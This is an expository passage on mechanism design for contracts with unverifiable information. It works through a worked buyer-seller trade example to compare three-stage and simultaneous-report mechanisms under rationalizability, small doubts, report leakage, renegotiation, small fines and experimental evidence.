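In this concept, each player has beliefs about the other players' plans at the start and at every later point. Bayes' rule links these beliefs, except after an event to which the player gave no chance at all. After such an event, the player may believe anything. The analyst then removes plans in rounds:

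1. Remove every plan that is not a best reply, at every point of the game, to any beliefs of this kind.
2. Remove every plan that is a best reply only if the player gives some chance, *at the start*, to plans removed in earlier rounds.
3. Repeat the second step until no more plans drop out.

The plans that remain are initially rationalizable. Here is what the procedure does to the three-stage mechanism with a fine of 9 when the good is worth 14:

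- *Round 1.* A rational buyer would buy after a challenge, because −1 is better than −2. Any plan to take the half chance drops out.
- *Round 2.* The seller starts out believing that the buyer would buy after a challenge. But if the seller also feels certain that the buyer will announce "high", an announcement of "low" is a surprise. The seller may now believe that this buyer would take the half chance, and accepting "low" is then a best reply.
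- *Round 3.* The buyer can therefore expect the seller to accept, so announcing "low" is a best reply too.

Further rounds remove nothing, so the price can be 10 even when both parties are rational and start out with unlimited confidence in each other's rationality.

In the simultaneous report mechanism with a fine of 20, the same three rounds lead to the truth:

- *Round 1.* A rational buyer buys after a mismatch. This uses only the buyer's own rationality.
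- *Round 2.* The seller believes that the buyer is rational, so "high" is the seller's best report whatever the buyer writes.
- *Round 3.* The buyer believes that the seller is rational and believes the buyer to be rational. The buyer therefore expects "high" from the seller, and reports "high" too.

The seller reports at the start, when the procedure still restricts beliefs, and never moves again, so no surprise can change what the seller does. A mismatch may well surprise the buyer, but the buyer is then choosing between two options that nobody else can affect, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the buyer thinks the seller is dishonest, confused or malicious.

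Sun proves that the general mechanism implements any choice rule in this sense, and Chen and colleagues state the result in their published article. The result also holds for subgame perfect equilibrium and other stricter concepts, because every plan they allow is initially rationalizable.

The seller also has less to fear from a confused buyer. If the good is worth 14 and the seller expects the buyer to report honestly, reporting "high" is better for the seller unless the buyer would choose wrongly after a mismatch more than 82 per cent of the time. But the buyer loses a safe option. In the three-stage mechanism, announcing "high" always gives the buyer 0, and with a fine of 20 honesty is better for the buyer if the seller would challenge a lie more than 25 per cent of the time. With simultaneous reports, an honest buyer pays the fine if the seller reports "low", so honesty is better only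 if the seller reports truthfully more than 57 per cent of the time.

Each step in the proof for the general mechanism uses one more level of belief, so the proof needs many levels for large groups. None of these beliefs is formed after a surprise, but people may not reason through that many levels. Aghion and colleagues cite experiments in which Elena Katok, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas found that participants carried out only a few such steps. Sefton and Yavas had earlier found that versions of a mechanism with eight and twelve stages worked worse than one with four, although only the longer versions gave people the right incentives in theory.

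### Games in which everyone moves once

John Moore's 1992 mechanism avoids the problem of trust after a surprise in another way. Each player moves only once, so nobody needs to predict what a player will do after surprising somebody. In one such game for the trade, the seller says "high" or "low". After "low", the good sells for 10. After "high", the buyer chooses between buying at 14 and paying 8 for a 50% chance of getting the good.

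A high-value buyer gets 0 from buying and −1 from the half chance, and so buys. A low-value buyer gets −4 from buying and −3 from the half chance, and so takes the half chance. Saying "high" therefore earns the seller 14 instead of 10 when the value is high, and 8 instead of 10 when it is low, so the price is always right without any fines.

This works because the seller doesn't want to understate the value, so the buyer only has to deter exaggeration. It also works because the seller has nothing to reveal. Suppose outsiders didn't know the seller's cost either. If the seller reported the value first, the buyer could respond and then report the cost, but someone would have to test that report by giving the seller a choice. The seller would then move twice, and the buyer would have to predict the choice of a seller who may just have behaved strangely.

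This is why Moore's mechanism suits only a narrow range of problems. Sun also objects to its reliance on large penalties. The simultaneous report mechanism also lets one person move twice, but the second move comes after everyone else has finished.

### Small doubts about the state

Small doubts about the state undo the three-stage mechanism because a seller who saw "high" may believe a buyer who announces "low". With simultaneous reports, the seller reports before hearing from the buyer. In the first pattern of errors from the 2012 analysis by Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 cases and the buyer's far less often. A seller who saw "high" is 99 per cent sure that the buyer did too, and reports on that basis. If each party expects the other to be truthful and the fine is 20, the average payoffs are as follows.

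| Who reports | Signal | Payoff from reporting the signal | Payoff from the other report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | high | 13.66 | −13.76 |
| Seller | low | 9.76 | −19.66 |
| Buyer | high | −0.12 | −11.84 |
| Buyer | low | −0.15 | −14.89 |

A mismatch hardly changes what a buyer who saw "high" thinks of the good, so the buyer still buys at 6.

The mechanism leaves a wide margin for error in the seller's signal. Suppose the buyer knows the value, the two values are equally likely, and the signal is equally likely to be wrong at either value. If the signal is wrong less than 17.6 per cent of the time, the seller does best to report truthfully, whatever the seller expects the buyer to report. The seller's report is then reliable enough that the buyer does best to be honest too.

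Honest mistakes still cost the parties money. Whenever the signals differ, each party pays 20 to the third party, and if the value is low, half the good's worth is also lost on average. The pair therefore loses 40 when the value is high and 45 when it is low. If the seller is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the average loss is about 0.4 per trade. At 10 per cent it is more than 4, when the good is worth 12 on average.

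Sun's general theorem covers any choice rule and any number of agents from two upwards. It says that the mechanism's outcomes stay close to the wanted ones in every situation close to complete information, where "close" has two parts:

- Each player's beliefs are nearly those of complete information. This applies to beliefs about the state, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on at every level.
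- Each player nearly knows their own preferences, and would still nearly know them after learning everything the others know.

The players need not agree on how likely the errors are. They may also have slight doubts about their own preferences, so the condition is a little weaker than strict private values. Because the mechanism is finite, only the first few levels of belief affect the outcome. In the trade, three rounds of reasoning determine the reports, so differences in the tenth level of belief have no effect.

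Sun points to a related result that mechanisms with only one round can also withstand small doubts if values are private and players avoid dominated messages.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

The 2012 impossibility theorem covers every finite staged mechanism for a non-monotonic rule, including the simultaneous report mechanism when the parties use it to implement the pricing rule.

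The proof uses a perturbation in which errors occur only when the value is 10. Suppose that one party then wrongly sees "high" 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that both parties always report "low", and that a buyer who saw "high" would respond to a mismatch by taking the half chance. The seller then gets 10 from reporting "low" and −20 from reporting "high", and a buyer who saw "high" gets about 4 from reporting "low" and −12 from reporting "high". Nobody gains by changing their report, so the good always sells for 10.

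As in the three-stage mechanism, the buyer must take the surprise as a sign that the seller saw "low". This belief is odd, but sequential equilibrium allows it.

Sun's theorem excludes these doubts because the buyer's knowledge of the value fails the second part of Sun's definition. However rare the errors are, a buyer who saw "high" and then learned that the seller saw "low" would be certain that the value is low. With the first pattern of errors, the same buyer would be nearly sure that the value is high, and surer as errors become rarer.

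The two theorems are consistent because they concern different types of doubt. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports that the 2012 result made monotonicity the central condition again. That is right if the designer must allow for every small doubt, but a designer who knows that each party's information bears only on that party's own preferences can ignore monotonicity.

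For the trade, whether the assumption holds depends on how much the buyer could learn from the seller. A buyer will buy at 6 as long as the good's expected value exceeds 12, so a high value must remain more likely than a low one. A buyer who wants the good for a purpose of their own will usually meet this condition, but one who suspects that the seller knows of a defect may not.

The mechanism also needs a seller who knows the buyer's value fairly well, and players who choose what is best for themselves. Initial rationalizability does not account for anger. If a high-value buyer lies and the seller tells the truth, then by refusing to buy, the buyer can give up a payoff of 1 to lower the seller's payoff by 46, from 26 to −20.

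### If one report leaks

All this assumes that neither party sees the other's report before writing their own, which a designer may not be able to guarantee. In online auctions, some bidders intercept other bids, and in financial markets, traders with faster connections react to orders before others can. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies games in which the designer sets the order of moves but cannot control what each player sees.

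Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium *leakage-proof* if no player acts on leaked moves. A second-price auction has one, because bidding your own value is best whatever the others bid. A first-price auction may not, since a bidder who sees a rival's bid can win by bidding slightly more. They prove that, setting aside any part of the game that equilibrium play never reaches, a game delivers the same expected payoffs under every possible pattern of leaks only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every combination of types can occur, which fits a trade where the seller is occasionally wrong about the value.

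The truthful equilibrium of the simultaneous report mechanism can fail if one player sees the other's report first, and the damage depends on whose report leaks. Suppose the buyer sees the seller's report, the value is low and the fine is 20. If the seller has written "high", the buyer loses 4 by agreeing and 15 by telling the truth, so the buyer agrees. Knowing this, the seller writes "high" whatever the value is, and the good always sells for 14. This happens even under complete information.

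Suppose the seller sees the buyer's report before reporting. Under complete information and backward induction, the outcome doesn't change, because the truth is the seller's best report whatever the buyer has written. But the game now has the same order of moves as the three-stage mechanism, and the same weaknesses.

| Who sees the other's report first | Value known to both | Seller's signal wrong 1% of the time |
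|---|---|---|
| Nobody | right price | right price whenever the signals agree |
| Seller | right price under backward induction, but not guaranteed under initial rationalizability | no truthful equilibrium in pure strategies |
| Buyer | always 14 | always 14 |

The seller would therefore like the buyer to see a report of "high". A promise to write "high" is not enough, because if a low-value buyer believed it and wrote "high", the seller would do better to write "low" and collect 20 instead of 14. The seller has to show the buyer a report that can no longer change. Contract parties can prevent the seller from doing so by handing sealed reports to a third party who opens them together, and Häfner and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that do the same for bids.

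Suspicion of a leak does little harm. Suppose the buyer reports truthfully unless they have seen the seller's report. The seller then gains from exaggerating only if they think the buyer has more than an 88 per cent chance of seeing it. The designer can also set the fine at 8.50. A low-value buyer who sees a false "high" then loses 3.50 by contradicting it and 4 by agreeing, so the seller no longer gains by exaggerating. But a difference of 0.50 gives the buyer only a weak incentive to contradict the report, and a high-value buyer who sees a mistaken "low" would still agree with it.

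### Asking less of the players

The protection against small doubts depends on the players starting close to complete information. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, drops this assumption. His mechanisms must work whatever the players initially believe about each other's types and however they revise those beliefs after a surprise. He also allows one player's information to affect another's preferences.

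Such mechanisms can implement fewer rules, because a rule must be *ex-post incentive compatible*. This means that truth-telling is best for each player whatever types the others have, as long as the others tell the truth. The pricing rule in the trade fails this condition, since a high-value buyer would rather claim a low value and pay 10. If the seller may know nothing about the value, no game can make the buyer pay 14 for a good that is worth 14. The simultaneous report mechanism avoids this problem because the seller knows the value and the fines give the seller a reason to report it.

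Müller also requires a version of monotonicity, but a weaker one than Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris had found necessary for one-round mechanisms. Stages therefore help even if the designer knows nothing about how players react to surprises, and they help more if the designer knows something about it. *Robust Virtual Implementation under Common Strong Belief in Rationality* (2016) assumes that a surprised player looks for an explanation in which the other player is still rational. Under this assumption and some limits on preferences, a designer who uses stages can implement every ex-post incentive compatible rule with probability close to one. Without the assumption, if preferences depend strongly enough on other people's information, the designer can implement only rules that always pick the same outcome with probability close to one, with or without stages.

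Researchers have also studied whether players need to reason about each other at all. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025), Soumen Banerjee, Yi-Chun Chen and Yifei Sun design a mechanism for people who learn by trial and error. Chen and Sun also helped invent the simultaneous report mechanism. Players in the new mechanism follow a rule from Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. After each round, a player works out how much more they would have earned if they had sent some other message every time they sent their current one, and switches to that message with a probability that rises with this regret.

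If everybody does this, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*, patterns in which a player who knows the message assigned to them, but not the others' messages, has no reason to send a different one. The mechanism of Banerjee and colleagues is a one-round game with a finite number of messages, and all its correlated equilibria lead to the intended outcome. In simulations of a bilateral trade, a buyer and seller who knew nothing of each other's preferences reached this outcome by responding only to regret.

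For players who learn from regret, the rule could be implemented in correlated equilibrium, but this works only for monotonic rules, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. This excludes the pricing rule in the trade. The simultaneous report mechanism can also fail with such learners. Suppose the value is 14, both parties keep writing "low", and the buyer plans to take the half chance after a mismatch. The reports always match, so the buyer never carries out the plan and never regrets it. The seller correctly calculates that writing "high" would have brought −20, so the seller has no regret either, and the good keeps selling for 10. To leave this pattern, the seller has to reason that the buyer would not really take the half chance.

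## Setting the size of the fines and preventing renegotiation

In the simultaneous report mechanism, the price is either 14 or 10 and the fine is 20. The fine deters lies only if the parties expect to have to pay it. The buyer may not have the cash, and a court may refuse to collect the fine, since common-law courts often reject a payment for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the loss. Hart does not think judges are the main obstacle, because many are clever enough to learn how such contracts work.

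The parties may also refuse to carry out the punishment. If the buyer's choice from the test pair contradicts the seller's report, the contract sends 40 to a third party and may leave the good with a seller who has no use for it. Both would be better off if they cancelled the contract, traded the good and kept the 40. If they expect to do this, the fines no longer deter them.

### What renegotiation does to the mechanism

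Suppose the parties can make a new deal after the buyer has chosen from the test pair, but before anyone pays a fine or draws the lottery, and that they split the gain equally. Suppose also that the state is high and the buyer has reported "low" while the seller has reported truthfully. Buying at 6 leaves the buyer with −12 and the seller with 26. These add up to 14, the full value of the good, so there is nothing to renegotiate. The half chance would leave them with −13 and −20, a total that is 47 below the value of the good. A new deal gives each of them half of the 47, so the buyer ends up with −13 + 23.50 = 10.50. The buyer therefore deliberately makes the wrong choice, the half chance, and earns more by lying than by reporting honestly.

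The same calculation for each pair of reports gives these payoffs.

| Reports (buyer, seller) | High state (buyer, seller) | Low state (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| high, low | 8, 6 | 4, 6 |
| low, high | 10.50, 3.50 | 7.50, 2.50 |
| low, low | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |

The buyer now always wants the reports to differ and the seller always wants them to match, so in equilibrium both randomize their reports. The average price is 8.21 in the high state and 8.06 in the low state, instead of the intended 14 and 10.

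Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, describe the same failure in the three-stage mechanism. An agent who has lied can benefit from making a justified challenge fail, because the parties will then share the money they owe the third party instead of paying it.

Renegotiation can also make the test pair fail, even if the parties cannot escape the fines. A buyer who does not win the good in the half chance can still bargain for it afterwards, and will pay 7 in the high state and 5 in the low state. The half chance is then worth 10.50 in the high state and 7.50 in the low state, more than buying at 6 is worth in either state. The designer can fix this by lowering the test price to 3. Buying is then worth 11 in the high state and 7 in the low state, so the buyer again prefers buying in the high state and the half chance in the low state. Maskin and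 Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, conclude that weakened punishments are usually the more serious problem in trades like this one.

### The limit on a contract that the parties can always reopen

Maskin and Moore prove that no contract between a buyer and a seller can avoid this if both are risk-neutral, no third party takes part and the two split the gains from renegotiation equally. The prices in the two states of the trade can then differ by at most 2, half the difference in value.

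They consider what happens if the buyer acts as if the value were low while the seller acts as if it were high. The contract must prescribe the same result, x, for this combination in both states.

- In the high state, the buyer can bring about x by pretending that the value is low. The high price therefore cannot exceed what the buyer would pay after x and any renegotiation.
- In the low state, the seller can bring about x by pretending that the value is high. The low price therefore cannot be less than what the seller would receive after x and any renegotiation.

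So the difference between the two prices can be no larger than the difference between the buyer's final payments after x in the two states. If x is a sale, the payment is the same in both states. If x is no sale, the parties bargain to a price of 7 or 5, depending on the state, a difference of 2. If x is a lottery between a sale and no sale, the difference is between 0 and 2.

Suppose the seller can raise the value from 10 to 14 by taking care, at a cost of 3. Care is worthwhile, but the seller gains at most 2 from it and so will not take it. With no contract, the price would be 7 if the seller took care and 5 otherwise, so in this case a contract adds nothing to the seller's incentive.

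The figure of one half comes from the equal split. If the seller could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, bargaining alone would produce prices just below 14 and 10. Hart points out that a contract could give the seller this power without mentioning quantity, quality or price. The seller would then get the full return on taking care, but the buyer would get no return on any investment of their own. The arrangement also needs a firm deadline, since otherwise the buyer can refuse the offer and keep bargaining. Hart knows of few contracts that do this.

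### Whether the parties can tie their hands

Hart and Moore (1988) had already concluded, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, that the parties' freedom to cancel a contract and write a new one severely limits what the original contract can achieve. The idea that firms own assets partly to protect their investments depends on this limit.

Maskin and Tirole think that contracts can deal with unverifiable information even if the parties cannot describe future events. The parties care only about what each outcome will be worth to them, so they can write the contract in those terms. A power plant and the mine that supplies it may not know which impurity will matter in ten years, but they may expect that some kind of coal will be worth 14 to the plant and cost the mine 3. The contract can set a price of 8 for coal that fits this description. When the time comes, one party names the coal,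 and the other can challenge the claim that it fits in a mechanism like Moore and Repullo's.

Even then, the parties don't have to describe every option in equilibrium. One party proposes a particular deal, and the other accepts it unless it gives them less than the mechanism would.

This works only for information that affects how people rank the remaining options. Suppose an owner wants to pay a manager according to last year's profit, which only the two of them know. By the time the manager is due to be paid, the profit no longer changes what either of them prefers. No mechanism can then elicit it, so the contract has to describe profit in a way a court can check.

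Maskin and Tirole also ask why rational parties would let themselves renegotiate. In *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Tirole sees a similar tension in the literature, which assumes both that people are fully rational and that contracts are costly to write.

The usual answer is that a court acts only when somebody sues, and two parties who both prefer a new deal have no reason to sue. Hart and Moore (1999) adopt this view in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, where they use a model to defend the idea of incomplete contracts against Maskin and Tirole's criticism.

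Maskin and Tirole's best reply is that the contract can give one party a reason to go to court. It can require that if either party produces evidence of a second deal, the other must pay them a large sum, say 100. If buyer and seller secretly agree to save the 40, each can gain 100 by exposing the agreement, so neither can trust the other to keep it secret. The parties could also register the contract publicly and play out the mechanism in front of an arbitrator.

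Hart noticed that the parties could get around this scheme by trading through a middleman instead of signing a second contract with each other. Maskin and Tirole respond that the contract could ban such trades after a deviation. But the payment of 100 is another large fine, so this solution relies on a court willing to enforce penalties.

Hart later wrote that the defence of incomplete contracts requires buyer and seller to be risk-neutral, unable to use a third party, and always able to renegotiate after the mechanism has ended. He found these assumptions uncomfortably strong. In Hart and Moore (2004), *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, the parties can partly commit themselves by agreeing on a list of outcomes and promising not to consider any others.

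### Random payments instead of fines

If the parties dislike risk, they can punish each other without paying a third party. Maskin and Moore give a simple mechanism for the trade. The seller announces the value, and if it is "low", the good sells for 10. If it is "high", the buyer can accept a price of 14 or challenge. A challenge cancels the sale, and the buyer makes a random payment to the seller. The parties then bargain over the good as usual and agree on a price of 7 or 5.

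For this to work, the random payment must be as bad for the buyer as a sure loss of between 7 and 9, but worth less than 5 to the seller. Suppose that each party, whatever their wealth, would pay about 0.50 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. The contract can then use a coin toss in which the buyer either pays the seller 26 or receives 14. The buyer pays 6 on average, and the risk costs each party about 2, so the toss costs the buyer about 8 and is worth about 4 to the seller.

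- In the high state, a challenge gives the buyer 7 − 8 = −1, so the buyer accepts the price of 14 and gets 0.
- In the low state, a challenge gives the buyer 5 − 8 = −3, which is better than paying 14 and losing 4.
- A seller who exaggerates therefore gets 5 + 4 = 9 instead of the 10 from telling the truth.

The less the parties dislike risk, the higher the stakes have to be. If they would pay only 0.05 to avoid the same bet of 10, the buyer has to pay 69 or receive 57. So this method does not help people who have little cash.

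The coin toss cannot prevent renegotiation if the parties have time to call it off and share what they save. Maskin and Moore therefore assume that a machine makes the random draw immediately. Maskin and Tirole, who use a random fine for failed challenges, argue that the timing is less of a problem than it seems. A party whose challenge is justified expects to win, and would refuse to cancel the penalty because without it the other party would have a reason to make the challenge fail. If the challenge was false, the parties would want to cancel the penalty, but a severe enough penalty still leaves the challenger worse off after bargaining.

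Hart suggested that a party could insure against the lottery's outcome. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties can keep the details of the randomising device secret, which would make insurance hard to arrange. Maskin and Moore disagree about whether such lotteries are practical, as they note in a footnote to their joint article. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, repeated the claim that risk-averse parties lose nothing by being unable to describe future events, even if they can renegotiate.

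The theory therefore favours Maskin and Tirole when people dislike risk and can commit to an immediate draw. Hart's strongest reply, in his Nobel lecture eighteen years after their article, was that he knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism, although rational parties ought to want one. He concluded that people are not fully rational, and changed his approach to contracts accordingly. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common and think limited rationality may explain it. However, the absence of these contracts does not show that renegotiation prevents them, since the fear and retaliation seen in experiments would also put people off.

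### Replacing one large fine with many rounds

Another approach is to make the fines so small that people can pay them and have little reason to avoid them. If a single report decides the price, limiting each person's total fines to 1 is not enough to deter lying, because a lie can be worth 4 to the buyer. In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima solved this problem by splitting the decision into many small parts. Glazer and Perry turned this scheme into a game in which people move one at a time, but their game needed at least three people and produced the desired outcome only with high probability. The first chapter of Sun's thesis removes both limits.

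The mechanism has K rounds of reports followed by two rounds of checks:

1. In each of the K rounds, every agent in turn reports the whole state. Each round decides a share 1/K of the outcome. In effect, the designer will draw one round at random and apply the outcome that its reports call for.
2. Each agent then reports their own type once more. Another agent can dispute this report, which leads to a choice between two lotteries that nearly always give the outcome of the first K rounds, so small fines are enough to keep these reports honest.
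3. The last agent whose report in the first K rounds differs from the checked types pays a fine of ε.

In the checks, an agent whose report another agent disputes pays 2ε, and an agent who makes a false dispute pays 3ε. Nobody can therefore pay more than 6ε in total. Let ξ be the largest difference between the wanted outcomes for any agent, and t the limit on fines. The mechanism works if

ξ/K < ε < t/6.

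In the trade, ξ is 4 and t is 1, so ε must be below 1/6, or about 0.167. K must then be greater than 24, so the mechanism needs 25 rounds of reports before the checks. With ε = 0.165, a false report in one round changes its author's payoff by at most 4/25 = 0.16, which is just less than the fine.

A single fine can protect all 25 rounds because only the last party to lie pays it. If both parties planned to lie in every round, the seller, who reports last, would do better to tell the truth in round 25. This would cost the seller at most 0.16 but save the 0.165 fine, because the buyer would now be the last to lie. The buyer, expecting this, would also prefer to tell the truth in round 25. The same reasoning applies to round 24, and so on back to the first round. If the mechanism fined every lie separately, a party who lied throughout would owe more than 4, which is no better than one large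 fine.

A buyer who lies alone in every round also pays only one fine, so the mechanism must make this unprofitable. With three or more agents, each round can follow the majority, but with two the designer has to choose an outcome for rounds in which the reports differ. Cancelling the share of the sale for those rounds does not always prevent lying. In the high state, if the buyer reports first in the last round and falsely says "low", the seller would get 10/25 = 0.40 by agreeing and nothing by contradicting the lie. The seller would therefore agree and pay the fine, and the buyer would gain 0.16.

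Sun's inequality compares only the desired outcomes, so the designer also has to keep the outcomes for mismatched reports within the same range. This is possible in the trade. If the buyer reports "high" and the seller reports "low", the good sells for 10. If the buyer reports "low" and the seller reports "high", the buyer pays 10 for a 5 in 7 chance of getting the good, which gives a high-value buyer a payoff of 0. The seller then always gets at least 10/25 from a round and no longer gains by agreeing to a lie.

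Small fines require a long game. The buyer and seller make 50 reports before the checks begin, and a limit of 0.10 on fines would require 241 rounds. The incentives are also weak. With 25 rounds, the gain from telling the truth rather than lying can be as small as 0.005. Doubling the number of rounds to 50 raises this margin to 0.085. Sun acknowledges that the length of the mechanism makes its simplicity debatable. In experiments, people worked through only a few steps of similar reasoning, which suggests that few players would follow the argument back from the last round to the first. Sun also notes that the mechanism still has bad equilibria when the parties have small doubts about the state.

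Sun considers the mechanism much less vulnerable to renegotiation because the fines are small. This is plausible if reopening a contract takes time or lawyers, since few people would spend more on renegotiating than they would save by avoiding the fine. But if renegotiation costs nothing, the parties will renegotiate to avoid even a small fine, and Maskin and Moore's limit applies again.

### Where the money goes

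A designer would like the payments to be *budget-balanced*, meaning that they add up to zero within the group. Then a disagreement would not waste money, and the parties would have less reason to renegotiate the contract.

With only two parties, it is difficult to keep the fines between them. In the trade, the buyer's fine of 20 can go to the seller if the seller's report was right. If the report was wrong, the seller must lose 20, but the money cannot go to the buyer, because the buyer would then gain far more by making the seller's report look wrong than the payoff of 1 at stake in the test pair. The payment that depends on the buyer's choice must therefore go to someone other than the two parties. If the parties dislike risk, the designer can instead keep the money between them and use a random payment to waste some of its value.

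With three or more people, someone outside the dispute can receive the fines. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl use the simultaneous report mechanism with fines of 60, 40 and 20.

| Dispute | Who pays a fine | Who wins or loses the same amount | If the second person is wrong, who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's type | Ann, 60 | Bob | Carl, 120 |
| Bob's type | Bob, 40 | Carl | Ann, 80 |
| Carl's type | Carl, 20 | Ann | Bob, 40 |

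These receipts do not undermine the incentives to be truthful. For example, if Ann lies about herself, Bob gets 60 by exposing her. If he repeats her lie instead, he can gain at most 40 from a later dispute about Carl and a better outcome worth less than 20, which together come to less than 60. With more people, the designer must choose the recipients carefully, because someone might otherwise ignore a lie in the hope of a larger payment from a later dispute.

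### Applying these methods to simultaneous reports

Sun states that the payments in the simultaneous report mechanism can also be made as small as the designer likes, and can balance when there are more than two players. Abreu and Matsushima's original scheme suits this mechanism well because everyone submits all their reports at once. Instead of taking turns for 25 rounds, the buyer and seller could each fill in a form with 25 lines. The game would be shorter, but each party would still have to work out line by line that the other will not lie. The outcome would then depend on many more levels of belief about what the other party knows and expects, so a small doubt at one level could matter more.

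Registration, arbitration and penalties for second contracts work the same way for any mechanism, because they restrict what the parties may do outside it. The designer can also require both parties to deposit their fines with a third party before they report, so that they cannot agree to take the money back and can renegotiate only over the good. With a test price of 3 and a deposit of 20 each, truthful reporting remains the only equilibrium in the trade, and any fine above 11.50 would be enough.

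But the third party must be trustworthy, because a fine of 20 is large enough for the seller and the third party to profit from colluding against an honest buyer. Hart doubts that anyone could enforce an agreement to collude, since the buyer and seller can declare such agreements illegitimate in their contract.

Random payments can replace the third party here too, if both parties dislike risk. The buyer pays the fine of 20 to the seller whenever the reports differ. If the buyer's choice shows that the seller's report was wrong, a coin toss decides whether the seller pays the buyer 85 or receives another 45. For people who would pay 0.50 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10, the toss is worth nothing to the buyer but is as bad for the seller as a certain loss of 40. The seller therefore still loses the equivalent of 20 overall, and the buyer gains nothing by choosing dishonestly.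 The money stays between the two parties, but they face a possible payment of 85 in a dispute over a price difference of 4.

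## How people play the simultaneous report mechanism

The fines in the simultaneous report mechanism can exceed the value of the trade, so the parties will accept it only if disputes are rare. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the mechanism did well at getting people to tell the truth, both when they knew the state and when their information was incomplete. It also led to more truth-telling and greater efficiency than various earlier mechanisms. When both parties had to invest before trading, it could produce efficient investment, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

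Under the three-stage mechanism, buyers lied in nearly a third of their reports on valuable goods even with perfect information, and most buyers in a later experiment opted out. The evidence for the simultaneous report mechanism comes from the team that proposed it, and no independent replication appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026.

### Truth-telling and efficiency

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that a pair actually obtains. A mechanism can do well on efficiency and badly on honesty. In the trade at 14 or 10 with a fine of 20, suppose the good is worth 14:

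| Reports (buyer, seller) | Price | Payoffs (buyer, seller) | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 14 | 0, 14 | 14 |
| low, low | 10 | 4, 10 | 14 |
| low, high | 6 after a dispute | −12, 26 | 14 |
| high, low | 6 after a dispute | −12, −14 | −26 |

The buyer and seller together lose no money when they report the same false value. They also lose nothing when the buyer lies and the seller reports truthfully, because the buyer's fine goes to the seller. They lose money only when the seller's report is wrong and the buyer's is right, since both fines then go to a third party. Efficiency therefore depends mostly on how accurately sellers report. The truth-telling rate also shows whether the price responds to the good's value, which matters for investment.

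### Fear of an honest report

In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, buyers on average thought the chance of a challenge was 30 per cent after an honest announcement and 59 per cent after a lie. Both beliefs can be true at once because a seller who hears the announcement can respond differently to honesty and to a lie.

With simultaneous reports and two possible values, the seller reports without knowing the buyer's report. If the buyer lies, a seller's report that contradicts the lie is the same report that would have agreed with the truth. A buyer who thinks an honest report has a 30 per cent chance of being disputed must therefore think a lie has a 70 per cent chance.

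To see how much this helps, suppose a designer uses the mechanism for the goods in that experiment, which are worth 70 or 20 and should sell for 35 or 10. If the reports differ, the buyer pays 40 and chooses whether to buy the good for 45. The seller gains 40 if the buyer's choice matches the seller's report and loses 40 otherwise. These rules give both parties the right incentives, but they punish an exposed lie more heavily than the original experiment did. The table separates the effects of these two changes for a buyer whose good is worth 70.

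| Rules | Chance of a dispute after honesty, after a lie | Average payoff from honesty | Average payoff from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three-stage payoffs | 30%, 59% | 17 | 36 |
| Heavier penalty, same beliefs | 30%, 59% | 20 | 16 |
| Heavier penalty, simultaneous reports | 30%, 70% | 20 | 7.50 |

The larger fine alone makes honesty the better choice, and simultaneous reports increase its advantage. Under the original payoffs, linking the two beliefs would not be enough, because lying would still earn 32 on average, compared with 17 for honesty. Beliefs might change with the fine, so this division between the two causes is only rough.

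With the heavier penalty and simultaneous reports, a buyer does better by reporting honestly only if they expect the seller to report the truth more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Retaliation

Buyers who punished justified challenges also undermined the three-stage mechanism. A lying buyer is just as able to take revenge under simultaneous reports, by taking the half chance instead of buying at 6.

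This threat affects the seller differently in the two mechanisms. Suppose every buyer who lies about a good worth 14 would retaliate. In the three-stage mechanism, a seller who hears "low" knows the buyer has lied and accepts every time, so the buyer can lie safely.

With simultaneous reports, the seller must report without knowing whether the buyer has lied. A seller who writes "high" gains 14 if the buyer is honest and loses 20 if the buyer lies and retaliates. A seller who writes "low" loses 14 if the buyer is honest, because the buyer then buys at 6 and the seller pays 20, and gains 10 if the buyer lies. Writing "high" is therefore better as long as fewer than 48 per cent of buyers lie. If sellers are honest, a buyer loses at least 12 by lying, so honest reports on both sides remain an equilibrium even though every liar would retaliate.

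Matching lies are then also an equilibrium. A seller who expects nearly every buyer to write "low" will also write "low", and the threat that supports this is now credible. Behaviour therefore depends on what people expect at the start.

Small lies make the problem harder. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, the price was 190 for a good reported as worth 260 and 175 for one reported as worth 240, with a fine of 250. Suppose the parties reported simultaneously, and a buyer whose report of 240 conflicted with the seller's report of 260 had to choose between buying at 245 and refusing. If all lying buyers refused, a seller whose good was worth 260 would report that value only if fewer than 31 per cent of buyers reported 240. In the original three-stage game, 54 per cent of buyers told small lies after high effort. If buyers behaved the same way in the simultaneous version, sellers would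 have good reason to report 240 too.

If the seller wrongly writes "low", an honest buyer with a high value is better off buying at 6. This is also the choice that hurts the seller most, leaving the seller with −14 instead of 20. An honest buyer therefore has no such conflict between anger and money.

Buyers may also feel less anger towards a seller who wrote the truth without seeing their report than towards one who read it and chose to challenge. Fehr and colleagues' model of retaliation does not predict this, because in it a buyer's grievance depends on how far the buyer's payoff falls below the expected payoff. The mechanism could lead to fewer disputes, milder reactions to them, or both, so a low overall rate of retaliation could reflect fewer disputes alone.

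### Competing explanations for the honesty

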